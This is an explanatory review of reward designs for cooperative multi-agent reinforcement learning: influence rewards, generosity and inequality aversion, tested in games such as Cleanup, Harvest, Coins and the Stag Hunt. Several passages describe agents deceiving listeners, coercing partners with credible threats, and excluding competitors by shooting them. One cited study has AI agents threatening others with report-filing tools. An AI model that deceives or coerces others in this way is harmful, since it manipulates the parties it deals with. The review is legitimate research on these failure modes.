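# Combining influence-seeking and prosocial rewards in training cooperative AI agents

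## Rewards, social dilemmas and two kinds of social motive

Reinforcement learning trains a software agent by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a number called a reward, and gradually shifts towards behaviour that earns more reward. When several agents learn in one environment and each one's reward depends only on its own success, the group often does badly because the agents deplete a shared resource or leave its upkeep to others. Since about 2017, researchers have tried to fix this by adding social terms to the reward. Some terms reward an agent for changing what other agents do. Others reward it when other agents do well, or penalise it when outcomes are unequal. A few designs combine these motives in a single reward, in the hope that the agent will influence its partners for the better.

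### How an agent learns from reward

At every time step the agent observes its surroundings, picks an action and receives a reward. Its policy is the rule that gives each action a probability in each situation. Wong, Bäck and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, state the usual aim of training: a policy with the highest expected return, where the return adds up the rewards of an episode and counts later ones for less,

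$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T}\gamma^{t} r_t\Big].$$

Here r_t is the reward at step t, and the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.99, a common setting in this field, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37 per cent of its undiscounted value, and one 500 steps away for less than 1 per cent. Long-delayed harm therefore has very little effect on the sum.

During training, the agent plays many episodes, and an algorithm adjusts its neural network so that actions followed by high returns become more likely. A3C and PPO, the two algorithms that recur in these experiments, also learn to estimate the return from each situation and use that estimate to calculate whether an action turned out better or worse than expected.

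When a second agent is also learning, the best policy for the first depends on what the second does, which keeps changing. Wong and colleagues call this the moving-target problem. Many experiments use no special method to deal with it. In *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (2017), by Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, each agent treats the others as part of the environment and does not reason about how they learn.

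Designers who dislike what their agents learn can leave the algorithm alone and change the reward. Alamiyan-Harandi and Ramazi (2023), in *Environmental-Impact Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, write the new reward as a weighted sum of what the game pays (the task reward) and an added "intrinsic" reward. With the social terms spelled out, the sum looks like this:

training reward = task reward + w × influence on others + η × others' rewards − a × amount behind − b × amount ahead

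The influence weight w sets how much the agent is rewarded for changing a partner's behaviour. The generosity weight η is the share of other agents' rewards that the agent receives as its own. The weight a sets the penalty for earning less than others, and b sets the penalty for earning more. A weight of zero removes its term, and most experiments use only one or two of the four. A mixed reward has a positive w and at least one positive prosocial weight (η, a or b). Researchers still judge the trained agents by the task reward, because an agent could earn a high influence reward while all the agents earn little from the task.

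### What makes a situation a social dilemma

In a social dilemma, each agent gains by defecting, but all do better if all cooperate than if all defect. The textbook case is the Prisoner's Dilemma, shown here with the payoffs that Leibo and colleagues use. Each cell lists the agent's own payoff first and its partner's second.

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
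| **Agent defects** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Defecting earns one point more than cooperating, whatever the partner does. Two agents that each follow their own interest therefore get 1 point each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating. Leibo and colleagues identify two motives for defecting. One is greed, because exploiting a cooperator earns more than cooperating with it (4 against 3). The other is fear, because defecting against a defector earns more than being exploited by it (1 against 0). Their formal definition of a social dilemma is a little wider than the everyday one, since it requires only one of these motives. It also requires that mutual cooperation earn more than mutual defection, being exploited, or taking turns at exploiting each other.

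Outside such tables, no single action counts as defecting. In a game where agents move around and gather food, cooperation is a property of a whole policy and comes in degrees. Leibo and colleagues therefore fill in the table by experiment. They have more and less aggressive trained policies play each other and record what each earns. For larger groups, *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2018) instead plots two curves, which show the average payoff to a cooperator and to a defector for each possible number of cooperators.

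### Cleanup, Harvest and Coins

Much of the research uses three small grid-world games. In Cleanup, usually played by five agents, an orchard lies some distance from a river. An agent gets 1 point for each apple it picks. Waste builds up in the river and slows the apples' growth, and every episode begins with too much waste for any apples to grow. An agent can go to the river and clear waste with a cleaning beam, but it gets no reward for this and can't pick apples while it is there. Agents cooperate by doing some of the cleaning and defect by waiting in the orchard. They can also punish each other with a fining beam, which takes 1 point from the user and 50 from the target for each hit.

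Hughes and colleagues checked that this is a dilemma. They removed some agents' ability to clean, gave the rest a small group reward to encourage cleaning, and compared how much reward the agents earned. When there were enough cleaners, an agent earned more by staying in the orchard than by cleaning, but a group of only free-riders earned nothing. *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game* (2025) finds the same incentive structure when people play.

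Agents trained only on their own reward usually fail at Cleanup. An agent that happens to try cleaning gets no immediate reward, because the apples come later, elsewhere, and mostly to others. Hughes and colleagues describe two obstacles: the group has to settle on a joint pattern of work, and each learner has to connect an action with a much later consequence. Their own-reward baseline overcame neither. The problem persists in smaller groups. Selfish agents came last in the two-agent Cleanup of *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (2026), over ten training runs, and *Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games via Conflict-Aware Gradient Adjustment* (2025) reports a similar failure with four agents. The failure is starkest in Escape Room, a simpler game in *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (2026), where pulling a lever only ever rewards another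 agent and selfish learners earn zero.

Cooperation in Harvest requires restraint, rather than work as in Cleanup. Apples grow back only near other apples. In Hughes and colleagues' version, a bare spot regrows an apple with probability 0.05 per step if three or more apples are close by, with probability 0.005 if there is one, and never if there are none. Cooperators leave the last apples in a patch, while defectors take them before someone else does.

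Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017), in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, studied agents learning an earlier form of this game. A single agent learned to harvest sustainably, so the algorithm is capable of learning the task. Agents in a group at first wandered at random, found plenty of apples and left the stock healthy. After about 900 episodes they had become efficient pickers, and they emptied the map of apples roughly halfway through each episode. At the low point they collected less than half of what they had collected by acting at random.

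Returns later recovered, though not through restraint. In this version a beam removes its target from play for 25 steps, and the agents learned to shoot each other. Fewer of them were harvesting at any moment, so the apples survived. *Gossip Agents* (2026) reads the episode the same way, as sustainability through the exclusion of competitors. A good total in Harvest is therefore weak evidence of cooperation until one knows how the agents reached it. (Hughes and colleagues replaced the removal beam with fines.)

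Coins has two players, each with a colour. Lerer and Peysakhovich (2017) introduced it on a five-by-five board in *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning*. Picking up any coin earns 1 point, but if the coin has the other player's colour, the other player loses 2. Taking the other player's coin therefore benefits the taker but leaves the pair one point worse off. *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022), a suite of multi-agent test games, compares these incentives to the Prisoner's Dilemma. *JaxMARL* (2023) points out that if both players ignore colour, each has an expected total of zero, because the points a player earns from all the coins it picks up are offset on average by the points it loses when its partner takes coins of its colour.

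Lerer and Peysakhovich's selfish pairs learned to take everything and averaged 2 points per player. Pairs trained on the sum of both players' rewards took only their own colour and averaged 68. However, these cooperative agents were easy to exploit. When paired with a selfish agent, a cooperator earned 58 points less than a selfish agent would have in its place.

Versions of these games differ between papers, so raw scores are seldom comparable even when the games share a name. The maps in *SocialJax* (2025), a faster reimplementation, differ from those in *Melting Pot 2.0*. *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* puts seven agents into its version of Harvest, and *Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games via Conflict-Aware Gradient Adjustment* starts two of its four Cleanup agents beside the orchard and two beside the waste.

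### Collective return and equality

Two numbers summarise how a group fared. The collective return is the sum of all agents' task rewards over an episode (the formula in Perolat and colleagues, and again in Hughes and colleagues, also divides by the episode's length). Equality is one minus the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that economists apply to incomes. For N agents with returns R₁ to R_N,

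$$\text{equality} = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i}\sum_{j}|R_i - R_j|}{2N\sum_{i}R_i}.$$

Suppose four agents play Cleanup. Three stay in the orchard and earn 40 each, while the fourth only cleans and earns 0. The collective return is 120. The fourth agent's return differs from each of the others by 40, and the double sum counts every pair twice, so the numerator is 2 × 3 × 40 = 240. The denominator is 2 × 4 × 120 = 960. The Gini coefficient is then 240 / 960 = 0.25, and equality is 1 − 0.25 = 0.75.

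| Returns of the four agents | Collective return | Equality |
|---|---|---|
| 25, 25, 25, 25 | 100 | 1.00 |
| 40, 40, 40, 0 | 120 | 0.75 |
| 45, 45, 15, 15 | 120 | 0.75 |

By collective return alone, the group whose cleaner earns nothing scores higher than the group that shares. Adding equality helps show the difference, but the last two rows still tie on both measures, even though only one of them contains an agent with nothing. The lowest individual return distinguishes them, and *Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games via Conflict-Aware Gradient Adjustment* reports it. Because equality is calculated from the Gini formula, it cannot fall below 0.25 with four agents and no negative returns, even if one agent takes everything. It also means little when fines or stolen coins push the total return close to zero.

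Agents trained on the group's rewards can end up with very unequal individual returns. In *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018) trained agents this way in Cleanup and found no solution with a collective return above 20 in which every agent scored above zero. In some Harvest runs, one agent never learned to pick apples. Collective return rose in those runs because the apples were easier to sustain with one fewer agent harvesting them, and the researchers discarded the runs.

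Language models can divide labour in the same way without being trained on the game's reward. In *OpenSocialJax* (2026), five copies of gpt-6-luna played a variant of Cleanup and wrote down lessons after each trial. One copy recorded that it had eaten 39 apples without entering the river. Another, in the same trial, had cleared 49 cells of waste and eaten no apples.

### Influence and concern for others

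The social terms in the reward come from separate traditions. Concern for others' outcomes comes from economics, where experiments had long shown that people do things a purely selfish player would not. In the Dictator game, for instance, one person decides how much of a sum to give a stranger, and most people give between 10 and 50 per cent. Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt proposed in 1999 that many people dislike unequal outcomes, and dislike being behind more than being ahead. Hughes and colleagues turned that idea into a training reward for Cleanup and Harvest. A more direct way to make an agent generous is to add its partner's reward to its own, as Lerer and Peysakhovich did for their cooperative pairs.

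The influence motive comes from work on robots and artificial life. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) credits Klyubin and colleagues (2005) with empowerment, a measure of how much an agent's available actions can affect its own future. Jaques and colleagues extended the idea to influence over other agents. Their reward increases with how much an agent's action changes what another agent is likely to do next. This reward is also practical because each agent only needs to observe, or model well, what the others do, while generosity and inequality aversion normally require it to observe the others' rewards.

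Alamiyan-Harandi and Ramazi classify influence and curiosity as "self-preferring" motives, and envy, guilt and empathy as social welfare motives. The split is apt because a measure of influence doesn't depend on whether the partner gains. In Harvest, for example, an agent might head for a distant patch, and its neighbour might follow and find apples. Or the agent might fire its beam, and the neighbour might flee, leaving good apples behind. The neighbour's behaviour changes sharply in both cases, so both can earn a high influence reward. Jaques and colleagues acknowledge that influence may be non-cooperative, and that the outcome may depend on the game and the weights.

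A prosocial term separates the two cases, because the neighbour's earnings rise in one and fall in the other. On its own, though, it is a noisy training signal, since others' earnings change for many reasons unrelated to the agent. The influence term picks out the moments when the agent's own action made a difference. This is an intuitive reason to combine the two terms, but simply adding them does not guarantee the intended result. If w is large enough, an agent still gains reward by driving its neighbour away, because the influence reward outweighs its share of the neighbour's loss.

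### Influence-seeking and power

In writing on AI safety, "influence-seeking" often refers to an AI system that gathers resources, access or authority because these help with almost any goal. The technical sense is far narrower and refers to a term in a training reward, computed from an action's effect on a partner's behaviour, usually within a step or two of a single game. Even empowerment, a related measure with a longer horizon, differs from power in the ordinary sense. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) treats empowerment as potential influence, measured in bits, with no goal in the formula, and has to connect it to what people can achieve through a separate argument.

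Behaviour that looks like power-seeking can also appear when the reward has no influence term. In one of Perolat and colleagues' experiments, only one of twelve agents had the removal beam. That agent, whose only reward was apples, learned to hold a territory and shoot intruders, and it earned more than any other agent.

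## Rewarding an agent for influencing others' actions

To calculate the influence reward, the training program used by Jaques and colleagues estimates after each move how differently a partner would probably have acted if the agent had done something else.

### Calculating the reward

Call the agent k and its partner j, and suppose that j can see what k has just done. The calculation has four steps.

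1. Agent k acts, and j's policy gives a probability to each action that j could take in response.
2. The program swaps in the other actions that k could have taken, holds everything else about the moment fixed, and reads off j's probabilities again for each one.
3. It averages all these distributions, with more weight on the actions that k was more likely to choose. The average describes how j would act if it knew nothing about k's choice.
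4. It measures the gap between j's response to the real action and this average. Agent k receives that gap as its influence reward, summed over all its partners.

As a formula:

$$c_k = \sum_{j \neq k} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\,p(a_j \mid a_k, z)\;\big\|\;p(a_j \mid z)\,\big], \qquad p(a_j \mid z) = \sum_{\tilde a_k} p(a_j \mid \tilde a_k, z)\,p(\tilde a_k \mid z)$$

Here a_k is the action that k took, ã_k runs over every action it could have taken, and z is the partner's observation and its network's memory. If the memory were not held fixed, an earlier event that affected both agents could be mistaken for influence. The training reward is the task reward plus w × c_k.

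D_KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution P lies from another, Q:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_a P(a)\,\log\frac{P(a)}{Q(a)}$$

If two people bet on j's next action and only the first saw what k did, she can spread her bets according to P, while the other has to use the average, Q. The KL divergence is the first person's average advantage. It is zero if k's choice made no difference to j.

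For example, suppose k can either walk to the orchard in Cleanup or stand still. Agent j goes to the orchard with probability 0.9 if k walks and 0.1 if k stands still, and otherwise keeps cleaning. When k does each half the time, j's average chance of going is 0.5, and k's reward for walking is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37. This reward changes if k walks more or less often, even if j responds the same way.

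| How often k walks | j's average chance of going | Reward for walking | Reward for standing still | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of the time | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| 10% of the time | 0.18 | 1.24 | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| Always | 0.90 | 0 | – | 0 |

As an action becomes rarer, agent k earns more influence reward each time it takes that action, because agent j's response differs more from j's usual behaviour, but k's average influence reward falls. If k always takes the same action, it earns no influence reward, however strongly j responds.

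### Influence as mutual information

The last column of the table is the mutual information between the two agents' actions: how much knowing one action reduces uncertainty about the other. The proof is short. By definition,

$$I(A_j; A_k \mid z) = \sum_{a_j}\sum_{a_k} p(a_k, a_j \mid z)\,\big[\log p(a_k, a_j \mid z) - \log p(a_j \mid z) - \log p(a_k \mid z)\big].$$

The joint probability p(a_k, a_j | z) equals p(a_k | z) × p(a_j | a_k, z). Substituting this makes the two log p(a_k | z) terms cancel, and the factor p(a_k | z) moves to the front:

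$$I(A_j; A_k \mid z) = \sum_{a_k} p(a_k \mid z) \sum_{a_j} p(a_j \mid a_k, z)\,\big[\log p(a_j \mid a_k, z) - \log p(a_j \mid z)\big].$$

The inner sum is the KL divergence between j's response to k's action and j's average response. With one partner, the whole expression is therefore the average influence reward across k's actions, weighted by how often k takes each one. Over many steps, an agent that maximises its influence reward also maximises mutual information, although Jaques and colleagues caution that what agents learn depends on how training goes. They prefer to reward single actions because mutual information is symmetric and does not show who influenced whom. Rewarding single actions also makes it easier for k to learn which of its actions changed j's behaviour.

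Mutual information can't exceed the uncertainty about k's action given what j already knows. To earn much of this reward, k therefore has to do things that j couldn't have predicted, and j has to respond to them. Acting at random would make k unpredictable but give j little reason to respond. Reacting to something that only k can see would make k unpredictable to j and also give j a reason to respond.

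Jaques and colleagues also tried replacing KL divergence with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which treats the two distributions symmetrically, and with pointwise mutual information, which uses only the action j actually took. They found that the choice of measure made little difference.

### Three versions

The simplest version takes j's probabilities directly from j's policy network. This requires centralised training, in which one program has access to every agent's network. It also requires an order of play, since j's and k's actions cannot each depend on the other. Jaques and colleagues therefore split the five agents into between one and four influencers, who move first in each time step, and responders. The responders' networks receive the influencers' actions as an input, even when an influencer is out of view.

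A separate message channel removes the need for this split. Each agent sends one symbol per time step from a small vocabulary, and every other agent receives it at the next step. The symbols have no built-in meaning. Each agent has one policy for moving, which learns from the task reward alone, and another for choosing symbols, which also learns from the influence reward. The formula is the same, with k's last message in place of its action. Training remains centralised because the program still reads the listeners' probabilities from their own networks.

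In the third version, each agent trains independently and estimates its own influence. Besides its policy, it has a second network, called a model of other agents, which learns to predict everyone's next action from their previous actions and from what the agent itself sees. The agent uses this model to estimate how others would have responded if it had acted differently. Poor predictions would make the reward noisy, so an agent is rewarded only for influencing agents in its field of view, where its predictions are better. Jaques and colleagues note that this could encourage agents to stay close together, which they consider reasonable because people also like company. This version needs no access to other agents' networks or rewards, but it assumes that every agent can observe what all the others just did.

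### Scores in Cleanup and Harvest

Jaques and colleagues trained groups of five agents with A3C, searched at random for good settings, and ran each setting with five random seeds. They took the inequality-aversion scores from Hughes and colleagues, whose agents could see one another's rewards. The final collective returns were:

| Training reward | Cleanup | Harvest |
|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | 89 | 485 |
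| Inequality aversion (earlier work) | 275 | 750 |
| Influence, with access to partners' policies | 190 | 1,073 |
| Influence, through messages | 166 | 951 |
| Influence, with a learned model of others | 392 | 588 |

Every version beat the agents trained on task reward alone in both games. Jaques and colleagues say in the main text that influence agents also surpassed the earlier scores of inequality-averse agents, but each version did so in only one game and scored lower in the other. The versions using direct access and messages did better in Harvest, and the version using a learned model did better in Cleanup.

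The gap between the influence agents and the task-reward agents also overstates what the influence reward contributed, because the influence agents had extra inputs or extra networks. For each version, Jaques and colleagues ran an ablation that kept these additions and removed only the influence reward. The additions often raised returns by themselves, both when agents saw others' actions and when they learned to predict them. The best evidence that the influence reward itself helps is that agents with it still did better than the ablated agents in all three experiments, though in the message experiment the researchers claim a significant lead only for most of training.

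These results took considerable tuning. The best influence weight w ranged from 0.146, for direct access in Cleanup, to 4.825, for messages in Harvest. In the direct-access and model versions, the researchers raised the weight gradually over training. The best direct-access setting in Cleanup had a single influencer and also rewarded the other agents for being influenced, so its score does not reflect the reward for exerting influence alone. The advantage did not depend on one lucky setting, since it held when the researchers plotted the five best settings for each method. It also held when they multiplied collective return by equality, so the influence agents did not get their higher totals by leaving some members with nothing.

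### Signalling by moving

To find out how influence led to cooperation, Jaques and colleagues examined episodes from high-scoring groups. In one Cleanup group with a single influencer, most agents wandered while they waited for apples to grow. The influencer moved only when it was going after an apple, so its movement carried information. When it set off towards an apple that another agent could not see, that agent could infer that there was food in that direction. Another time, it turned away from the orchard, which signaled to an agent cleaning the river that no apples had grown yet.

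Jaques and colleagues describe this as a binary code and compare it to the waggle dance of bees. They saw a similar effect in Harvest. The behaviour fits the mathematics, because the influencer was reacting to things its partners couldn't see, and they had good reason to respond. But these are selected episodes, with no count of how often such signals occurred. The design also made signalling easier, because the responders received the influencer's action even when they couldn't see it.

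The message channel let the researchers measure signalling more systematically, by checking how consistently an agent's symbols matched its own actions and how much information a symbol carried about a listener's next action. Agents whose messages were trained on task reward alone showed almost no coordination through the channel. Influence-trained agents used symbols more consistently, and their listeners responded occasionally. An agent's influence rose above its own average in fewer than 10 per cent of time steps, and strong coordination appeared only in those steps. In Cleanup, the best setting gave the task reward no weight in training the messages, so influence alone was enough to produce a working code.

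In a separate test, one agent starts inside a closed box. A second agent can open the box or eat from an endless supply of apples outside. Agents trained on task reward never opened the box. Those with the influence reward opened it in 88 per cent of runs, usually within the first few steps. In the plotted run, the influence reward spiked as the box opened.

This confirms that the influence reward can produce a helpful act without any task reward. It is a weak test of whether the influence reward favours help over harm, because the most influential action available was also the helpful one. A game in which the second agent could either free its partner or lock it in would have tested that.

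### Uncooperative influence

As in the earlier Harvest example, helpful and harmful influence can earn the same reward. If the probabilities in the Cleanup calculation above were reversed, so that j avoided the orchard whenever k walked there, every influence reward in the table would stay the same. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* points out that influence need not benefit the influencing agent either.

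*Reciprocal Reward Influence Encourages Cooperation From Self-Interested Agents* (2024) makes the related criticism that KL divergence treats actions as unrelated labels, so it misses how the partner's behaviour changed. Switching from stepping left to stepping right can count as much as switching from stepping left to firing a beam. A measure that accounted for how different the actions are would fix this, but it still wouldn't show whether the change benefited anyone.

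Jaques and colleagues concede that agents can use their actions to influence others uncooperatively, but argue that messages avoid this problem because a listener can ignore them. The listener's movements are trained only on its own task reward, so it should learn to respond only to messages that help it earn more reward. A speaker would then gain influence only by sending messages that are useful to the listener.

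Their supporting evidence is that, across 100 combinations of settings and random seeds, agents that were more influenced by messages also tended to earn more task reward. The correlation was 0.67 in Cleanup and 0.34 in Harvest, with p < 0.001 in both. This fits the argument, but it could have other explanations. In a group that is doing well, there are more apples to signal about and more apples to eat, so influence and reward could rise together even if the messages added little. A more direct test would be to block messages to some trained listeners and measure whether their reward fell.

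The argument also relies on repeated interaction, as Jaques and colleagues acknowledge. A speaker that sends false messages loses its influence once listeners learn to ignore it, but in a one-off encounter nothing stops it from lying. Much of this learning happens during the listener's training, so a listener that has finished training might keep trusting a new, dishonest speaker.

Even with repeated interaction, a speaker whose messages are useful to the listener on average can still deceive it some of the time. A listener that can't tell true messages from false ones will keep responding as long as it benefits on average. If nine honest messages each lead it to an apple and a tenth, false message makes it lose three, it still gains six apples by listening, so the speaker can keep deceiving it one time in ten. A message that helps the listener can also harm the group. In Harvest, a signal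 that leads an agent to the last apples in a patch raises that agent's return but destroys the patch.

Threats are a more serious problem, because repetition makes them more effective. Suppose a speaker in Harvest always sends the same symbol before firing its fining beam, but does not fire if the listener leaves. The listener loses 50 points if it stays and, say, five apples worth one point each if it leaves, so it will learn to leave. The message is useful in the narrow sense that heeding it saves 45 points, but the listener would have been better off if the speaker had never threatened it.

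The coercion experiments in *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026) use the same structure with AI agents in workplace scenarios. One agent has tools for filing reports against another agent or a named person, and can make its threats credible by filing one report before threatening to file another. The target can ignore the messages, but it can't ignore the consequences if the first agent carries out its threats.

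The free-listener argument does support the narrower claim that if the speaker cannot punish the listener and the two agents keep learning together, messages that reliably hurt the listener should stop influencing it. Jaques and colleagues also cite a 1982 result by the economists Crawford and Sobel that cheap talk conveys less information when two parties' interests overlap less. So when interests conflict, listeners will probably ignore the channel and the speaker will earn no influence reward.

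The other two versions lack this protection because agents influence each other through their actions in the game, and an agent can't ignore a neighbour that blocks its way or fines it. This matters most for the version with a learned model, because it makes the fewest assumptions about access and is therefore the easiest to use outside a laboratory.

### Results from other researchers

Later experiments found smaller and less consistent benefits. Alamiyan-Harandi and Ramazi trained influence agents as a comparison for their own method, without tuning the settings. In Cleanup, using PPO, the influence agents scored 554.2 on average, 14 per cent more than the 484.4 scored by agents trained on task reward alone. In Harvest, using A3C and four agents, the influence agents scored 475.5, 24 per cent less than the 622.2 scored by agents trained on task reward alone. With PPO in Harvest, all the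 methods tested scored about the same.

Their Cleanup result also shows how much scores depend on the learning algorithm. With PPO and no social reward, their agents scored 484.4, while the best influence agents in the original experiments scored 392. The two sets of runs are not a controlled comparison, but plain PPO agents outscored plain A3C agents (484.4 against 89) by much more than the influence reward added in any of Alamiyan-Harandi and Ramazi's runs.

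Heemskerk's (2020) master's thesis, *Social curiosity in deep multi-agent reinforcement learning*, found no conclusive evidence that influence or curiosity rewards changed results in either game when agents were trained with untuned PPO. PPO also failed to learn Harvest at all. The open-source code for the two games, which Jaques helped write, does not settle the question either. A copy published by timf34, *Sequential Social Dilemma Games*, shows only untuned PPO results and lists A3C, the algorithm used in the original experiments, as not yet tested with this code.

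In other games, the results are mostly worse. *Learning to Balance Altruism and Self-interest Based on Empathy in Mixed-Motive Games* (2024) reports that, over five seeds, the influence reward hardly raised collective return in Coins or in a harder four-agent Cleanup, where agents had to walk up to the waste to clear it. Tang, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Punishment for Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games*, gave influence agents an extra action for punishing others and tested them in four games, also with five seeds. In Coins, the agents learned to leave some, but not all, of their partner's coins alone. In a game where an agent loses 4 points for clearing a pile of snow and every agent gains 6, they learned to clear snow, but more slowly than agents trained with the researchers' own method.

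The same influence agents failed in a stag hunt, in which two or more agents can catch a stag and share 10 points, or each can catch a hare alone for 1 point. They settled for hares, even though the game rewards the kind of coordination that the influence reward is supposed to encourage. In a foraging game, some agents could permanently lower the value of everyone else's berries by picking forbidden ones, and the influence reward did not teach the group to stop them.

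These researchers were all testing methods of their own, so they had less reason than Jaques and colleagues to find the best settings for the influence reward. Their results suggest that the reward needs careful tuning and that a designer can't count on it to produce cooperation in a new game, but they don't show that it can't work in the games they tested.

### Variants from 2025 and 2026

Much of the later work keeps the counterfactual comparison but changes what it measures. *Focusing Influence Mechanism for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists earlier methods that reward agents for encouraging helpful behaviour in others, discouraging unwanted actions, shaping other agents' returns and changing the state of the environment. In *PIMAEX*, Kölle, Tochtermann and colleagues (2025) combine influence with curiosity by having agents reward their peers for influence that leads them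 to new situations. This is meant to improve exploration, but it can also reward influence that leads to bad situations.

Two designs also check whether the influence helped the team. *MAGIC* (2026) measures influence beyond the partner's next action. It uses a learned model to predict how the game would unfold after the agent's real action and after a substitute, and the agent's score depends on how much its teammates' predicted futures differ. A gate then adjusts this score according to whether the team is doing better than expected. *CARGO* (2026), a method for cooperative driving, is closer to the original design. It measures how much one vehicle's action affects another's next action, and combines this with how much that next action contributes to the team.

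Either check would stop an agent from earning a large bonus for driving its neighbour away from food, as long as the neighbour's loss lowers the team's score. However, both checks require a measure of the team's performance during training, which the original influence reward did not need.

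## Rewarding an agent for others' gains

The most direct way to tie an agent's training to how its partners fare is to pay it a share of what they earn. For agent i, with task reward r_i,

$$\text{training reward}_i = r_i + \eta \sum_{j \neq i} r_j.$$

At η = 0 the agent is selfish. At η = 1 every agent trains on the group's total, and above 1 a partner's point counts for more than the agent's own. Because the term is a sum over partners, it grows with the group. At η = 0.5, a single partner has half the agent's own weight, but four partners together have twice its weight. Some researchers use the partners' average instead, so the same η can give partners' rewards a different total weight in different papers.

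### The Stag Hunt

In a Stag Hunt, two players choose between hunting a stag, which succeeds only if both take part, and foraging, which either can do alone. Swapping the 3 and the 4 in the earlier Prisoner's Dilemma produces one:

| | Partner hunts | Partner forages |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent hunts** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **Agent forages** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Greed is no longer a reason to defect, since foraging while the partner hunts earns 3 and joining the hunt earns 4. Fear is still a reason, because an agent that hunts alone earns nothing. Joint hunting and joint foraging are both stable, in that neither player gains by switching alone. Learners often still end up foraging, because an agent forages when it doubts that its partner will hunt, which gives the partner more reason to forage too.

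Let p be the probability, in the agent's estimate, that its partner will hunt. A selfish agent expects 4p from hunting and 3p + (1 − p) from foraging, so it hunts only if p is above 0.5. With a generosity term, hunting alone is no longer worthless, because the partner's 3 points bring the agent 3η. The two expected training rewards become

$$\text{hunt: } 4(1+\eta)p + 3\eta(1-p), \qquad \text{forage: } 3p + (1+\eta)(1-p),$$

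and hunting is the better choice when p exceeds

$$p^* = \frac{1-2\eta}{2(1+\eta)}.$$

| η | Hunting alone | Both foraging | Confidence needed to hunt (p*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 1.25 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0 |

At η = 0.5, the agent does at least as well by hunting, whatever its partner does. But hunting is safe only under the training reward, because a lone hunter still gets nothing in the game itself.

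How much generosity helps depends on what a forager gains when its partner hunts. In many versions, a forager gets the same payoff whether or not its partner hunts. A lone hunter then does worse than if it had foraged, and its partner gains nothing, so no finite η brings the threshold down to zero. For example, with payoffs of 2 for hunting together, 1 for foraging and −2 for hunting alone, raising η from 0 to 1 lowers p* from 0.75 to 0.375, so the generous agent still needs some confidence that its partner will hunt.

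### One generous agent among selfish ones

A designer often controls only one of the learners. Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017) proved in *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones* that making either player more generous widens the range of starting beliefs from which both end up hunting. The generous agent starts hunting on weaker evidence. Its selfish partner sees this, becomes more confident, and eventually hunts out of self-interest. The generous agent collects 4 points instead of 1, so even a designer who cares only about that agent's task reward may benefit from making it generous.

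The proof assumes that each player holds a belief about its partner and chooses the best response to that belief. Peysakhovich and Lerer also simulated agents that learn by trial and error, using η = 0 and η = 1. They mostly avoided values above 1 because an agent with η up to 1 sacrifices its own reward only when its partner gains at least as much. In the two-player table game, making one agent generous worked almost as well as making both generous, but neither guaranteed that the agents would hunt together.

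Larger groups were harder to influence. In a star-shaped network of five agents, where each outer agent played only with the centre, a generous agent at the centre greatly raised the chance that everyone hunted. A single generous agent had little effect when all five played with one another. In a "weak-link" game, where the lowest effort in the group determines everyone's benefit and each player's own effort reduces its payoff, coordination stayed poor even with five generous agents.

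The learning process mattered as well as the payoffs. In one grid game, players could pick young plants for 1 point or wait for ripe ones, which gave both players 2 points. Having one generous agent helped, because agents moving at random often came across ripe plants and learned that waiting earned more. A generous agent helped little in a grid version of the Stag Hunt, in which the stag chased the nearest agent. During early exploration the stag usually caught that agent alone, so even a generous agent learned to avoid the stag.

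Peysakhovich and Lerer also point out that others' rewards add noise when the agent has little effect on them, which can slow learning. If the partner does not adapt, the agent does better by being selfish.

### A higher total, unequally shared

Cleanup and Harvest raise the question of who gets the proceeds, which hardly comes up in the Stag Hunt. As a comparison for their influence reward, Jaques and colleagues trained five agents with the generosity formula above and searched for the best η between 0 and 2, which was 0.85 in both games. Collective return rose, but equality was extremely low. As mentioned earlier, every Cleanup solution above 20 points that these agents found left at least one of them without a positive return.

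A sum of rewards permits this because it hardly registers who earned what. Write C for the collective return and R_i for the agent's own return. Ignoring discounting, the agent's training return is then

$$R_i + \eta\,(C - R_i) = (1-\eta)\,R_i + \eta\,C.$$

At η = 1 the separate term for the agent's own return drops out. At η = 0.85 that term has a weight of only 0.15, so moving an apple from one agent to another barely changes either one's training reward. Suppose one of five agents cleans all day and eats nothing, while the others eat 40 apples each. The cleaner's training return is 0.85 × 160 = 136. If all five shared the cleaning and ate 30 apples each, its training return would be 30 + 0.85 × 120 = 132. Training therefore favours the arrangement in which the cleaner never eats, as long as specialising produces a few more apples than taking turns. Specialising may well do so in Cleanup,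 because walking between the river and the orchard takes time.

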